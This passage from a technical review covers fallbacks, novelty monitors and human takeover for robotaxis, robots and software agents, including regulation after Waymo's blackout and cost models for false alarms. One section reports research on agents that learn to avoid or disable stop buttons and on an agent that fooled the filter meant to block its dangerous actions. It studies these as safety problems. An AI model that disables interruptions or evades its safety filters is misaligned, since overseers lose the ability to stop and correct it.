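Smith also considers what the car does while it waits for an answer. On SAE's scale of driving automation, a Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a Level 3 system may rely on a person. If a car pauses in a traffic lane in a way a human driver would not, Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the better classification. By that standard, waiting is itself a fallback and has to meet the same conditions as any other halt.

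### Waymo's changes

In January, Waymo told the regulator about two technical changes. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, so the company can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests.

At the city hearing on 2 March, the company apologised and described better staffing for major incidents, but gave no figure for the additional staff. KQED reported that the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, which is about 43 cars per operator even if all 70 work at once. The company also didn't commit to linking the cars' software to the city's notices to avoid an area, as the fire and emergency departments had recommended.

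Marking a blackout region is a sensible fix because one human judgement then applies to every car in the region, but it only helps with blackouts. In an earthquake or a flood, the cars would send requests about cracked roads or standing water, and an alert that counts requests about traffic signals might not go off. Counting all requests would cover more kinds of novelty.

Later events suggest that the problem extends beyond traffic lights. In July 2026, Lurie asked the state for new standards for major events and emergencies after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

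### The regulators' response

After the blackout, outside experts asked for rules on remote assistance. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that regulators should demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. Waymo, however, told the Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking to address.

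California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the cars themselves, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main ones:

- Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can order cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.
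- Remote drivers and assistants must meet standards for licensing and training.
- Companies must report vehicle immobilisations.
- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, or the places, speeds and weather in which its cars drive.

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. They implement a 2024 state law, so the blackout did not prompt all of them.

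These rules address whether firefighters and dispatchers can reach a human. The 30-second limit does not apply to requests from the cars themselves, which caused the jams. A company could answer every fire captain on time while its cars wait ten minutes at an intersection. The duty to report immobilisations may reveal such waits, but only afterwards.

In July, Pho (2026) reported in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* on proposed federal standards that would keep robotaxis from blocking emergency vehicles. In August, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that the Public Utilities Commission had approved Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border.

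### Novelty that reaches a whole fleet at once

Staffing plans usually treat requests for help as independent. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots, and each needs help 1% of the time. On average, 10 robots need help at any moment. If requests are independent, more than 20 robots need help at once less than 0.2% of the time, so a staff of 20 would seem more than enough.

Now suppose a blackout affects 300 of the robots and half of them ask for help at once, leaving 20 people with 150 requests. If each request takes a minute, the last robots wait 7 minutes before anybody looks at their problem, even if no new requests arrive. Under the calculation that assumed independent requests, this would have been practically impossible.

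Novelty tends to produce such surges because weather, power cuts and public events affect many machines in the same place, and because robots in a fleet usually run copies of the same policy, with the same gaps in training. If one copy can't interpret a dark traffic signal or a street full of people, the others can't either. A software update can also introduce a new weakness in all of them at once.

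A surge also raises the penalty for asking, α, which YRC-Bench holds fixed. Each new request delays those behind it, so the effective α rises with the length of the queue. In the example above, leaving everything to the expert was best at α = 0.1 and worst at α = 0.9. An agent using a rule tuned on quiet days would therefore ask too often in an emergency.

The designer could make the robots ask for help less often as the queue grows, but then they would act alone in the conditions that made them ask. This is tolerable only if they have a reasonable fallback of their own. A car that expects a long wait could pull over where it blocks nobody before it reaches the dark intersection. The fleet's control centre could also stop sending cars into the area. Waymo suspended its service about an hour after the surge began, but a limit on expected waiting time could trigger the same decision within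 minutes.

Sorting the requests by urgency would also help. An assistant's first minute does more good for a car blocking an ambulance than for one parked at the kerb. Judging urgency requires information about the whole fleet, since a single car may be unable to tell that a dozen others are stuck behind it.

Replacing the human helpers with a more capable AI agent would ease the shortage, because a company can run many copies of an agent at short notice. But the copies would share their mistakes. Seventy copies of one model may send every car into a flooded street, whereas seventy people would probably misjudge it in different ways and at different times. Marking a region for the whole fleet carries the same risk. If an operator marks the wrong streets, every car there relies on the error, so such an instruction deserves a second check before it goes out.

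## Giving control back, and what interventions teach the agent

Developers also have to decide when the nominal policy can take over again after a fallback. A delivery robot that meets a wet patch in the morning, for example, should not still be moving slowly through the building all afternoon. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the original Simplex architecture, the decision module disabled the nominal policy after one dangerous command, and the backup controller stayed in control until somebody switched the policy on again.

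This rule suits rare alarms that usually have a serious cause, because it gives engineers time to find the fault. But novelty alarms are often false, and after each false one the robot would lose the rest of its shift or need a visit from a technician. The opposite rule returns control to the agent as soon as the score drops below the threshold. If the score hovers near the threshold, control switches back and forth.

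### Two thresholds and a minimum time

Suppose the delivery robot drives onto a damp floor and its novelty score, the gap between predicted and actual position, changes as in the table below. N means the nominal policy is in charge, and F means the fallback is. The first rule uses a single threshold of 2 centimetres. The second starts the fallback above 2 centimetres and ends it only below 1 centimetre.

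| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (cm) | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| One threshold | N | F | N | F | N | F | N | N | N | N |
| Two thresholds | N | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | N | N |

Control switches six times with one threshold but only twice with two. The lower threshold matches the robot's ordinary errors on dry floors, which stay under 1 centimetre. If it were set at 0.3 centimetres, the robot might stay in fallback long after the floor had dried.

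Two thresholds do not prevent flipping if the score swings widely. If a dry tile lowers the score to 0.9 at step 5, the robot returns control at that step and takes it away again at step 6. A minimum time in fallback prevents this. With a minimum of six steps, the robot cannot return control before step 8, and it waits until step 9 because the score is 1.3 at step 8.

Jäger and colleagues call this minimum the dwell time, a term from the theory of systems that switch between controllers. Two controllers can each keep a machine stable and still destabilise it if it alternates quickly between them. Their rule lets the nominal policy act only if the next predicted state is in the backup's safe region and

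t ≥ t_F + T_d,

where t_F is the time at which the backup took over and T_d is the dwell time. A looser version, the average dwell time, allows some quick switches if the average interval is long enough.

The minimum time should apply only to leaving the fallback. If the nominal policy had to stay in control for at least a second, the robot could not brake for a staircase during that second.

A novelty score can also fall while the novel condition is still present. If the fallback is to halt, the robot predicts its own position perfectly while it stands still, so the score falls even on a wet floor. After the minimum time, the robot drives off, slides, and halts again. A better check would be to creep forward and brake. If the robot slows at 0.5 metres per second squared instead of 2, the floor is still wet.

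### The Neural Simplex Architecture

Phan and colleagues designed a version of Simplex that returns control automatically and retrains the nominal policy while the backup is in control. The condition for returning control must be stricter than the absence of a reason to switch to the backup, so that control does not flip back and forth. They propose two ways to achieve this.

One way to decide when to return control is to simulate the nominal policy for a number of steps and return control if it would not trigger the backup in that time. Phan and colleagues did this for an artificial pancreas, simulating 10 steps. An earlier design by other researchers required the system to stay safe for the next two steps no matter what any controller did. Phan and colleagues consider that more conservative because it ignores how the nominal policy behaves.

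The other is to require a margin. Their simulated rover, which had to reach a target among obstacles, returned control when the nearest obstacle was at least

m × v_max × dt + d_safe + d_brake + ε

away. Here v_max is the top speed (0.8 metres per second), dt is the control period (0.1 seconds), d_safe is the required clearance (0.2 metres), d_brake is the braking distance from top speed (0.2 metres), and ε is an allowance for gaps between the distance sensors (0.01 metres). With m = 5, this comes to 0.81 metres. At top speed, the backup takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The difference of 0.4 metres guarantees the policy at least four steps before another switch.

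If the model is accurate, the choice of return condition does not affect safety, because the decision module still checks every command after the return. The rest of the Simplex guarantee also depends on an accurate model. A system with a dry-floor model would return control at once on a wet floor, so after a novelty alarm it should also wait for the novelty score to fall.

#### Retraining in shadow mode

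While the backup is in charge, the nominal policy runs in shadow mode: it proposes actions, but the machine does not execute them. At each step:

1. The policy proposes an action for the current state, with some random noise added so that it tries a wider range of actions.
2. A simulator calculates the state that this action would have led to.
3. If the action would have triggered the backup, it gets a large penalty. Otherwise it gets the ordinary reward for performance.
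4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy with this sample.

The system never trains the policy on the backup's actions, since that could teach it to imitate a controller that performs worse. Phan and colleagues tested this kind of training on a simulated pendulum. They trained some policies by replacing each dangerous action with the backup's and learning from the replacement, and others by penalising the dangerous action. In 1,000 test runs without a backup, every run by a policy trained on replacements ended in a dangerous action, and no run by a policy trained with penalties did. This held for both learning algorithms they tried.

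#### The rover and the pancreas

The rover drove from 10,000 random starting points, and the backup took over in 456 of these runs. The backup was in control for 70,974 steps, so the policy received about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the policy without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting points at each stage of retraining.

| Outcome in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
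|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed a dangerous action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, which focused on situations where the policy had gone wrong, though the number of runs that ran out of time rose before it fell. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the retraining filled gaps in the policy's experience of a familiar field but did not test whether the rover could learn to cope with a new one.

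The fallback also takes time. In the 456 runs, the backup was in control for an average of 156 steps, more than the 139 steps the policy needed on average for a complete run. The backup stops, turns to a random safe heading and drives until the return condition holds, without steering toward the target.

The artificial pancreas delivered insulin to a simulated patient, and its backup switched the pump off. The backup took over if, after the next dose, stopping the pump could no longer keep blood sugar above 4 millimoles per litre. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the original policy. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When tested without the backup, the original policy reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained policy did so in none.

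This is a large gain from a very poor starting point. Phan and colleagues also report only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that each led to retraining.

In both cases, the policy was tested in the same simulator used to judge the actions. If a real patient or floor differed from the simulator, the samples would be misleading. Phan and colleagues leave such mismatches to future work.

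### What an agent can learn from being interrupted

The Neural Simplex Architecture controls what the policy learns from an intervention. If an agent simply goes on training while fallbacks interrupt it, it can learn three unwanted lessons:

- Relying on the backup: the robot drives at full speed towards the stairs, because something has always braked for it.
- Avoiding the trigger: the robot takes long detours around a corridor where an operator often stops it, or finds a way to disable the stop button.
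- Provoking the backup: if a human takeover completes the delivery and the robot still gets the reward, it can pay to raise an alarm at every difficult doorway.

#### Relying on the backup

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, some with runtime assurance and some without. Runtime assurance is the general term for monitors that override unsafe actions. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They trained ten agents in each configuration and tested each agent 100 times with the assurance on and 100 times with it off. If an agent's performance dropped sharply without the assurance, it had become dependent on it.

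This sometimes happened. Pendulum agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on data that recorded their own actions all succeeded either way. The docking results below come from PPO agents whose monitor simulated the backup at each step to decide whether to switch to it.

| Task | Penalty for each intervention | Success with assurance | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
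| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. Results also varied between agents that differed only in their random seed, so a developer has to test each trained agent with the backup turned off.

Success rates can also hide unsafe behaviour. 2D docking agents trained with a monitor that used a precomputed safe region, but without a penalty, succeeded in 85% of runs with the monitor on and 83% with it off. With it off, however, they broke a safety limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Agents trained with the penalty broke one on about 1 step in 700. Agents trained with neither the monitor nor the penalty also broke the limits often, so the monitor did not cause the habit. It kept training safe, but agents learned to respect the limits only when trained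 with the penalty.

Like Phan and colleagues, Hamilton and colleagues got poor results from replacing the agent's action with the backup's in the training data. PPO agents trained this way never docked in the 2D test with the precomputed safe region. The 2026 edition of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* seems to recommend the opposite. It advises training the critic, which estimates the value of actions, on the executed action. Recording the executed action is accurate, but if it is the only action recorded, the agent never learns what was wrong with the one it proposed. *RECREG* (2026) instead changes how the task policy estimates future reward to account for safety.

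Hamilton and colleagues found that penalising safety violations and training without assurance worked best overall. When training itself has to be safe, they recommend assurance with a penalty.

Relying on a backup does little harm if the backup is always available. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a controller learns how long it can wait between updates. Removing the override and its penalty cut the average wait on a pendulum from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds, so the policy had been using the protection to wait longer. But novelty can disable a backup. If a wet floor weakens the robot's brakes, a policy that has learned to leave braking to the backup will reach the stairs at full speed.

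#### Which learning rules ignore interruptions

A penalty is reasonable if the agent caused the intervention, but often it did not. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, working outside is worth at most 0.5 on average. It learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

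Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They first model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of a change in the world. Whether the agent then learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning rule.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two classic algorithms that estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

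- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a_next)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and a_next is the action the agent actually takes there.

Suppose the delivery robot is about to enter a corridor where driving on is worth 10 and braking is worth 2, and an operator makes it brake half the time. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, Q-learning's target is always 9, because it uses the value of the best next action whatever the robot does. Sarsa's target is 9 or 1.8, depending on whether the operator intervenes, and averages 5.4. If a detour is worth 7, only Sarsa learns to take it. Orseau and Armstrong remove Sarsa's bias by replacing a_next in the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

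Their proof for these algorithms requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions cannot always take effect. In one of their schedules, a stop command works at step t with probability 1 − c/ln t, where c is between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore about 1 command in 14 after a million steps. With a smaller c, the robot ignores fewer commands but learns more slowly what its own action would have led to. Each ignored command at the top of a staircase could cause a fall. The Neural Simplex Architecture avoids this problem by trying the dangerous action in a simulator.

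Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another, and Sarsa is on-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction does not predict how an algorithm reacts to interruptions, since a variant of Sarsa can be on-policy and still ignore them. The reaction depends on what the algorithm optimises:

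- Algorithms that assume the agent's chosen action will go ahead, such as Q-learning and the modified Sarsa, ignore overrides.
- Algorithms that learn from the action actually taken, such as ordinary Sarsa, can learn to avoid states where overrides restrict them.
- Algorithms that only compare the total reward of whole policies, such as evolution strategies, can also learn to choose actions that do not trigger the override.

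The off-switch test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) shows an agent's incentive to disable interruptions. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal on a grid and loses 1 point per step. On the way, it crosses a cell that, half the time, stops it until the end of the run, which can last 100 steps. It can instead take a longer path over a button that disables the interruption. The agent loses a few points by taking the extra steps but about 150 if it is interrupted, so it scores highest by pressing the button. Leike and colleagues want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

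Similarly, in an experiment by Saunders and colleagues that Langlois and Everitt cite, the agent found inputs that fooled the learned filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

Ignoring overrides also has a drawback, because an agent that assumes its chosen actions are always carried out will not learn to avoid damaging itself. If rough floors wear out the delivery robot's steering, the robot keeps planning as if the steering worked.

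#### What a novelty alarm should teach

If an alarm prevented a real failure, the robot should learn to avoid what it did, but it should learn nothing from a false alarm. Penalising every alarm would teach the robot to avoid the newly painted green corridor, which would then stay unfamiliar. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. A developer could instead have people review the alarms and penalise only those that followed from the robot's own mistakes, though this takes time and people will sometimes disagree.

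### Learning from novelty instead of only flagging it

Behdin and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that detecting and flagging novelty is not enough. The world is more complex than any agent can represent, so a deployed agent will keep meeting situations that its policy handles badly. They argue that an agent should never stop learning if it still receives a reward signal during deployment, a setting they call measurable deployment.

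Their main examples are commercial. Cursor Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types, handled over 400 million requests a day and collected feedback for an updated model every 1.5 to 2 hours. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders learned from each outcome and earned the company over $30 million more a year. Lyft first tested it by alternating between the old and new systems in live operation.

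They also argue that a fixed policy, even a thoroughly tested one, is not necessarily safer, because as the world changes it either gets worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. For example, a robot whose fixed policy can't handle wet floors would need its fallback every time somebody mopped, even after years of use.

The strongest reply is that learning takes time and errors, and a fallback exists to prevent those errors. The robot on the wet floor near the stairs has half a second to brake. The rover's 71,000 updates took about two hours of driving under the backup, even with a simulator supplying the dangerous samples. Without a simulator, a robot can learn how bad a fall is only by falling. Cursor and Lyft could learn from mistakes because a poor code suggestion delays a programmer only a moment and a poor match delays a rider only a few minutes.

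Behdin and colleagues accept part of this. They advise developers to keep fallback policies ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. They also limit their claim to systems with reliable feedback, which excludes, for example, a home robot vacuum cleaner that gets feedback only occasionally.

The two approaches can work together if the fallback handles the first encounters and the policy learns from them afterwards. The robot could brake on the first wet floors, practise on them at low speed, and drive there normally only after passing tests.

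Developers should update the novelty detector only after the new policy has passed its tests on wet floors. If they retrain the detector on recordings from wet floors before the policy has learned to drive on those floors, the novelty score falls, the alarm stops, and the robot takes the wet corridor at full speed.

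## What false alarms cost and where to set the threshold

A developer has to choose how high the novelty score may rise before the fallback starts. The best threshold depends on how serious false alarms and missed detections are, how often the policy fails, and how much harm the fallback can still prevent by the time the alarm is raised.

### A single decision

Suppose the system decides only once whether to start the fallback, and the nominal policy would fail with probability p. Let C be the cost of a needless fallback and B the loss that a needed one avoids. Starting the fallback gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays if pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

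p > C / (B + C).

Suppose a fall down the stairs does 100 times as much harm as a halt, and a halt always prevents the fall. A needless halt does 1 unit of harm, so C = 1. A needed halt prevents 100 units but still does 1, because the robot has to wait for somebody to come, so B = 99. The robot should therefore halt as soon as the chance of a fall exceeds 1%, even though the policy would then succeed nearly 99 times out of 100.

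B, the loss that a needed halt avoids, depends on the fallback as well as on the failure. If braking on a wet floor prevents only half the falls, B averages 49 and the threshold rises to 2%. If the robot's front wheels are already over the top stair, a halt avoids nothing, so it isn't justified however likely a failure is.

The rule requires a probability, but a novelty score isn't one. A developer can convert scores into probabilities by running the policy many times, grouping the runs by score and counting the failures in each group. This takes a lot of data when the threshold is low, since 300 runs with a failure rate of 1% contain only about 3 failures. Conformal prediction can limit false alarms without any failure data, but the developer still has to decide which false alarm rate is worth accepting.

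### When failures are rare

The earlier halting example, with 1 failure in 100 episodes, had eleven needless stops for every useful one. Suppose instead that the policy fails in 1 delivery in 1,000, and a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the failing deliveries and 5% of the others. In 100,000 deliveries, it catches 90 of the 100 failures and interrupts 4,995 deliveries that would have succeeded. Only 1.8% of its 5,085 alarms are real.

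With C = 1 and B = 99, the monitor is still worth having, because it avoids 90 × 99 = 8,910 units of loss while its false alarms add 4,995. If a fall did only 20 times as much harm as a halt, the monitor would avoid only 90 × 19 = 1,710 units and would do more harm than good.

A monitor that pays overall may still have its threshold in the wrong place. Suppose a slightly lower threshold would catch 95% of the failures and raise the false alarm rate to 6%. The five extra failures are worth 495, and the 999 extra halts cost 999, so the change makes things worse. In general, lowering the threshold pays only if

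(extra share of failures caught) / (extra share of successes interrupted) > (1 − p)C / (pB).

Here p is the failure rate over all deliveries, and the right-hand side is about 10. A threshold change that adds one percentage point of false alarms is therefore worthwhile only if it also adds at least about ten points of detection.

### A decision at every step

False alarms add up over a delivery, as in the earlier example with 200 steps. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 1,000-step delivery has about a 63% chance of at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In the example, the monitor would halt about 63,000 good deliveries to prevent at most 100 falls. Keeping the chance at 5% per delivery would require a rate of no more than one false alarm in about 19,500 steps. If false alarms clustered in the same deliveries, the per-step rate could be higher.

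A robot that decides repeatedly can also wait for another reading before halting. Suppose the chance of failure is 5%. Halting at once gains 0.05 × 99 − 0.95 × 1 = 4 units on average. Suppose also that the next reading would show for certain whether the policy will fail, and that halting then would still work with probability q. Waiting gains 0.05 × 99 × q, or 4.95q, on average, because the robot never halts needlessly. Waiting is therefore better only if q exceeds about 81%.

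In an open corridor, q is close to 1 and the robot has time for another look. On the wet floor 3 metres from the stairs, the robot has five steps to start braking before q drops sharply. The single-decision rule would give both places the same threshold, but the robot should wait longer in the corridor and act sooner near the stairs.

#### Alarm rules from business processes

Business process researchers studied this timing problem before the recent wave of robot monitors. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) considers systems that watch a case, such as a loan application, and alert an employee when it seems likely to end badly. Its cost model includes the cost of intervening, the cost of the bad outcome, the compensation due when the intervention was needless, and the intervention's effectiveness, meaning the share of the bad outcome it avoids.

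If an intervention costs c_in, the bad outcome c_out and the compensation c_com, and the effectiveness is e, the single-decision rule becomes

p > (c_in + c_com) / (e × c_out + c_com).

A check can become less effective as a case goes on. The Dutch agency UWV, for example, pays unemployment benefits every month, and some customers keep receiving them after finding a job. UWV cannot always recover money it has already paid, so a late check saves less than an early one. With c_in = 1, c_out = 100 and no compensation, the threshold is 1% if a check saves everything and 10% if it saves a tenth.

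Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues let the threshold change as a case progresses and chose its values by computing the total cost on records of past cases. They also tested delaying the alarm, raising it only if the estimated probability stays above the threshold for several events in a row. On records from a bank, an Italian police unit and UWV, they found that changing the threshold during a case and delaying the alarm could both lower the net cost.

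These results apply only partly to robots. In the business cases, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues could assume that waiting for the next event would not change that event. A robot keeps moving while it waits, and at 1.5 metres per second each step of delay brings it 15 centimetres closer to the stairs.

### RESCUE: testing an alarm together with its fallback

A simulator can return to an earlier moment and try something else, so it can show what would have happened with and without the fallback. In October 2026, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied this method, which they called RESCUE, to robot arms. They tested two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on a set of simulated manipulation tasks and on a version with added disturbances.

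The study ran 1,562 episodes, 262 of which failed, and saved the complete state of the robot and its policy every 8 or 10 steps. It then restored saved states and continued from each one several times with small random disturbances, producing 128,340 branches. In some branches the policy carried on, while in others the arm first performed a fixed recovery manoeuvre. The arm froze, lowered and released any load it was holding, drew back, and returned control to the policy. The manoeuvre took 20 or 30 of the 220 steps that an episode allows.

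#### What the fallback could still achieve

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues called a state recoverable if at least one available response had an estimated success rate of 50% or more. They estimated the rate cautiously so that a few lucky branches would not make a state count as recoverable.

With disturbances, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 episodes. Of these, 14 contained a state from which the policy could recover by carrying on, and 33 contained one from which it could recover using the recovery manoeuvre. The median last recoverable state was at step 44 for carrying on and step 64 for the manoeuvre. In 32 episodes, no saved state was recoverable with either response.

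The manoeuvre did not help everywhere. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures contained a recoverable state whichever response was used. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its actions, the manoeuvre reduced the number of failures with a recoverable state from 50 of 51 to 43 in one condition and from 51 of 87 to 41 in another.

When the policy could only carry on, each monitor raised its alarm after the last recoverable state in more than half of the episodes where the two could be compared. But a random alarm also came too late in roughly 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, because the chance to recover usually ended early. A late alarm is therefore weak evidence that one monitor is worse than another.

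#### The break-even false alarm rate

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then asked when it is worth stopping the arm, resetting the scene and trying again. They measured every loss in resets and weighted time so that the duration of a median successful episode counts as 0.1 resets. A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time. Stopping an attempt that would have succeeded adds an unnecessary reset and a new attempt that may fail.

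The two sides balance at the false alarm rate

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × [d × c × (T_f − t_d)] / [1 + c × (t_fa − T_s) + C_never],

where c is the cost of one step and C_never is the expected cost of completing a task if the system never intervenes. Stopping pays only if the share of successful attempts that the monitor interrupts is below f*. The other symbols are in the table, with the values for a simple monitor that counts the steps since the arm last made a noticeable movement.

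| Quantity | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that fail (p) | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| Share of failures with an alarm (d) | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Length of a failed attempt (T_f) | 220 steps | 220 steps |
| Average time of the alarm in failed attempts (t_d) | step 133.0 | step 129.3 |
| Average time of a false alarm (t_fa) | step 61.9 | step 62.7 |
| Average length the interrupted good attempts would have had (T_s) | 116.0 steps | 128.9 steps |
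| Cost of never intervening (C_never) | 0.2972 resets | 0.2551 resets |
| Affordable false alarm rate (f*) | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, a median success takes 97 steps, so c is 0.1/97, or about 0.00103 resets. The calculation goes as follows:

1. An alarm in a failing attempt saves 220 − 133 = 87 steps, worth 0.090 resets.
2. A false alarm costs 1 reset, saves 54 steps of the interrupted attempt (0.056 resets) and requires a new attempt at an average cost of 0.297. The total is 1.241 resets.
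3. For every successful attempt there are 0.1372/0.8628 = 0.159 failed ones, and the monitor catches 87.9% of them.
4. The affordable rate is therefore 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.241 = 1.01%.

The single-decision rule gives the same answer. With B = 0.090 and C = 1.241, alarms must be correct more than 93% of the time to be worthwhile. At the actual rate of 7.25%, about 66% were correct. The monitor raised the cost of a completed task by 0.0835 resets (95% confidence interval 0.029 to 0.139).

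Better detection would not have helped much. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step would need a false alarm rate no higher than 2.8–3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% with π0.5. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the monitor's threshold for a 5% rate, which would have been too high even if it had not risen to 7.25% on new episodes.

#### No gain on the strong policies

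They also tested three other kinds of monitor: one that measured how abruptly the commands changed, one that measured disagreement between actions sampled from the same policy, and a network trained on OpenVLA-OFT's internal activations. On the two strong policies, none of the monitors showed a lower cost than never intervening. The trained network ranked failures well, but its false alarm rate averaged 26.5% on new tasks, against a target of 5%, and it added about 0.5 resets per completed task.

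Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the monitors on several sets of episodes. The monitor passed in 61 of 75 comparisons on five standard measures of detection accuracy and timing, but no monitor passed in the 15 comparisons of cost against never intervening. Part of the discrepancy comes from episode length. Every failure ran to the limit of 220 steps, so a score that counted the total steps in an episode separated failures from successes perfectly.

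Choosing thresholds to minimise cost did not make the monitors useful either. In five of eight cases, the threshold with the lowest cost on the validation data was so high that the monitor raised no alarms on the test data.

On the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, which failed more often, the trained network lowered the cost in three of six evaluations. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a condition where 34% of attempts failed. A high failure rate gives the monitor more failures to cut short, but it also makes each false alarm more harmful, because the new attempt is more likely to fail too. In the weakest condition, even a detector that caught every failure would lower the cost only if its false alarm rate stayed below about 10%.

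#### Adding the cost of damage

These results come from a simulator in which every failure was a timeout, meaning the arm ran out of steps and nothing broke. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the costs instead of measuring them in a workplace, and they note that real hardware can add damage and delays. This affects the verdict because a fallback that only saves time has little benefit to outweigh a needless reset.

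The formula can be extended to include damage from failures. This extension and its figures are illustrative and do not come from the RESCUE experiments. Suppose each unprevented failure does damage equivalent to 5 resets, and every alarm in a failing attempt comes in time to prevent the failure. For OpenVLA-OFT, a correct alarm then saves 0.090 + 5 = 5.090 resets.

The damage also raises the cost of never intervening. Each completed task comes with 0.159 failed attempts on average, so C_never increases by 0.159 × 5 = 0.795, from 0.297 to 1.092. A false alarm becomes more expensive as a result, because the new attempt may end in damage. Its cost rises from 1.241 to 2.036 resets, and the affordable false alarm rate becomes

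0.159 × 0.879 × 5.090 / 2.036 ≈ 35%.

Without the correction to C_never, the result would be 57%, which is far too generous. At 35%, the monitor with a false alarm rate of 7.25% is clearly worth using. The monitor would break even if each failure caused damage equal to only about 0.6 resets.

It is optimistic to assume that every alarm prevents the damage, since this monitor raises its alarm at step 133 on average. If the alarm came in time for half of the failures it catches, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate would fall to about 18%. The monitor would still break even if it prevented the damage in about a fifth of the failures it catches. A developer with a real arm therefore needs to know when in an episode the damage happens, which cannot be determined from a set of timeouts.

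### Interventions on software agents

Studies of language-model agents in 2026 also found that predicting a failure is not enough to prevent it. A software agent cannot brake as a vehicle can, so its fallback is usually a warning, a restart or a handover to a stronger model.

#### Warnings and undone steps

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic model to predict whether an agent would fail. When the predicted probability passed a threshold, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again or added a warning to its instructions. On tasks it had not seen, the critic gave a sample from a failing run a higher probability of failure than a sample from a successful run about 94% of the time.

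On a set of questions that require several searches, one agent's success rate nevertheless fell from 64% to 38% when the system undid its actions on the critic's advice. Other agents lost a few points or nothing. Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with a formula of the same form as C/(B + C). If r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and d the share of successful runs that it spoils, intervening raises the success rate only if

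p > d / (r + d),

where p is the agent's failure rate without help.

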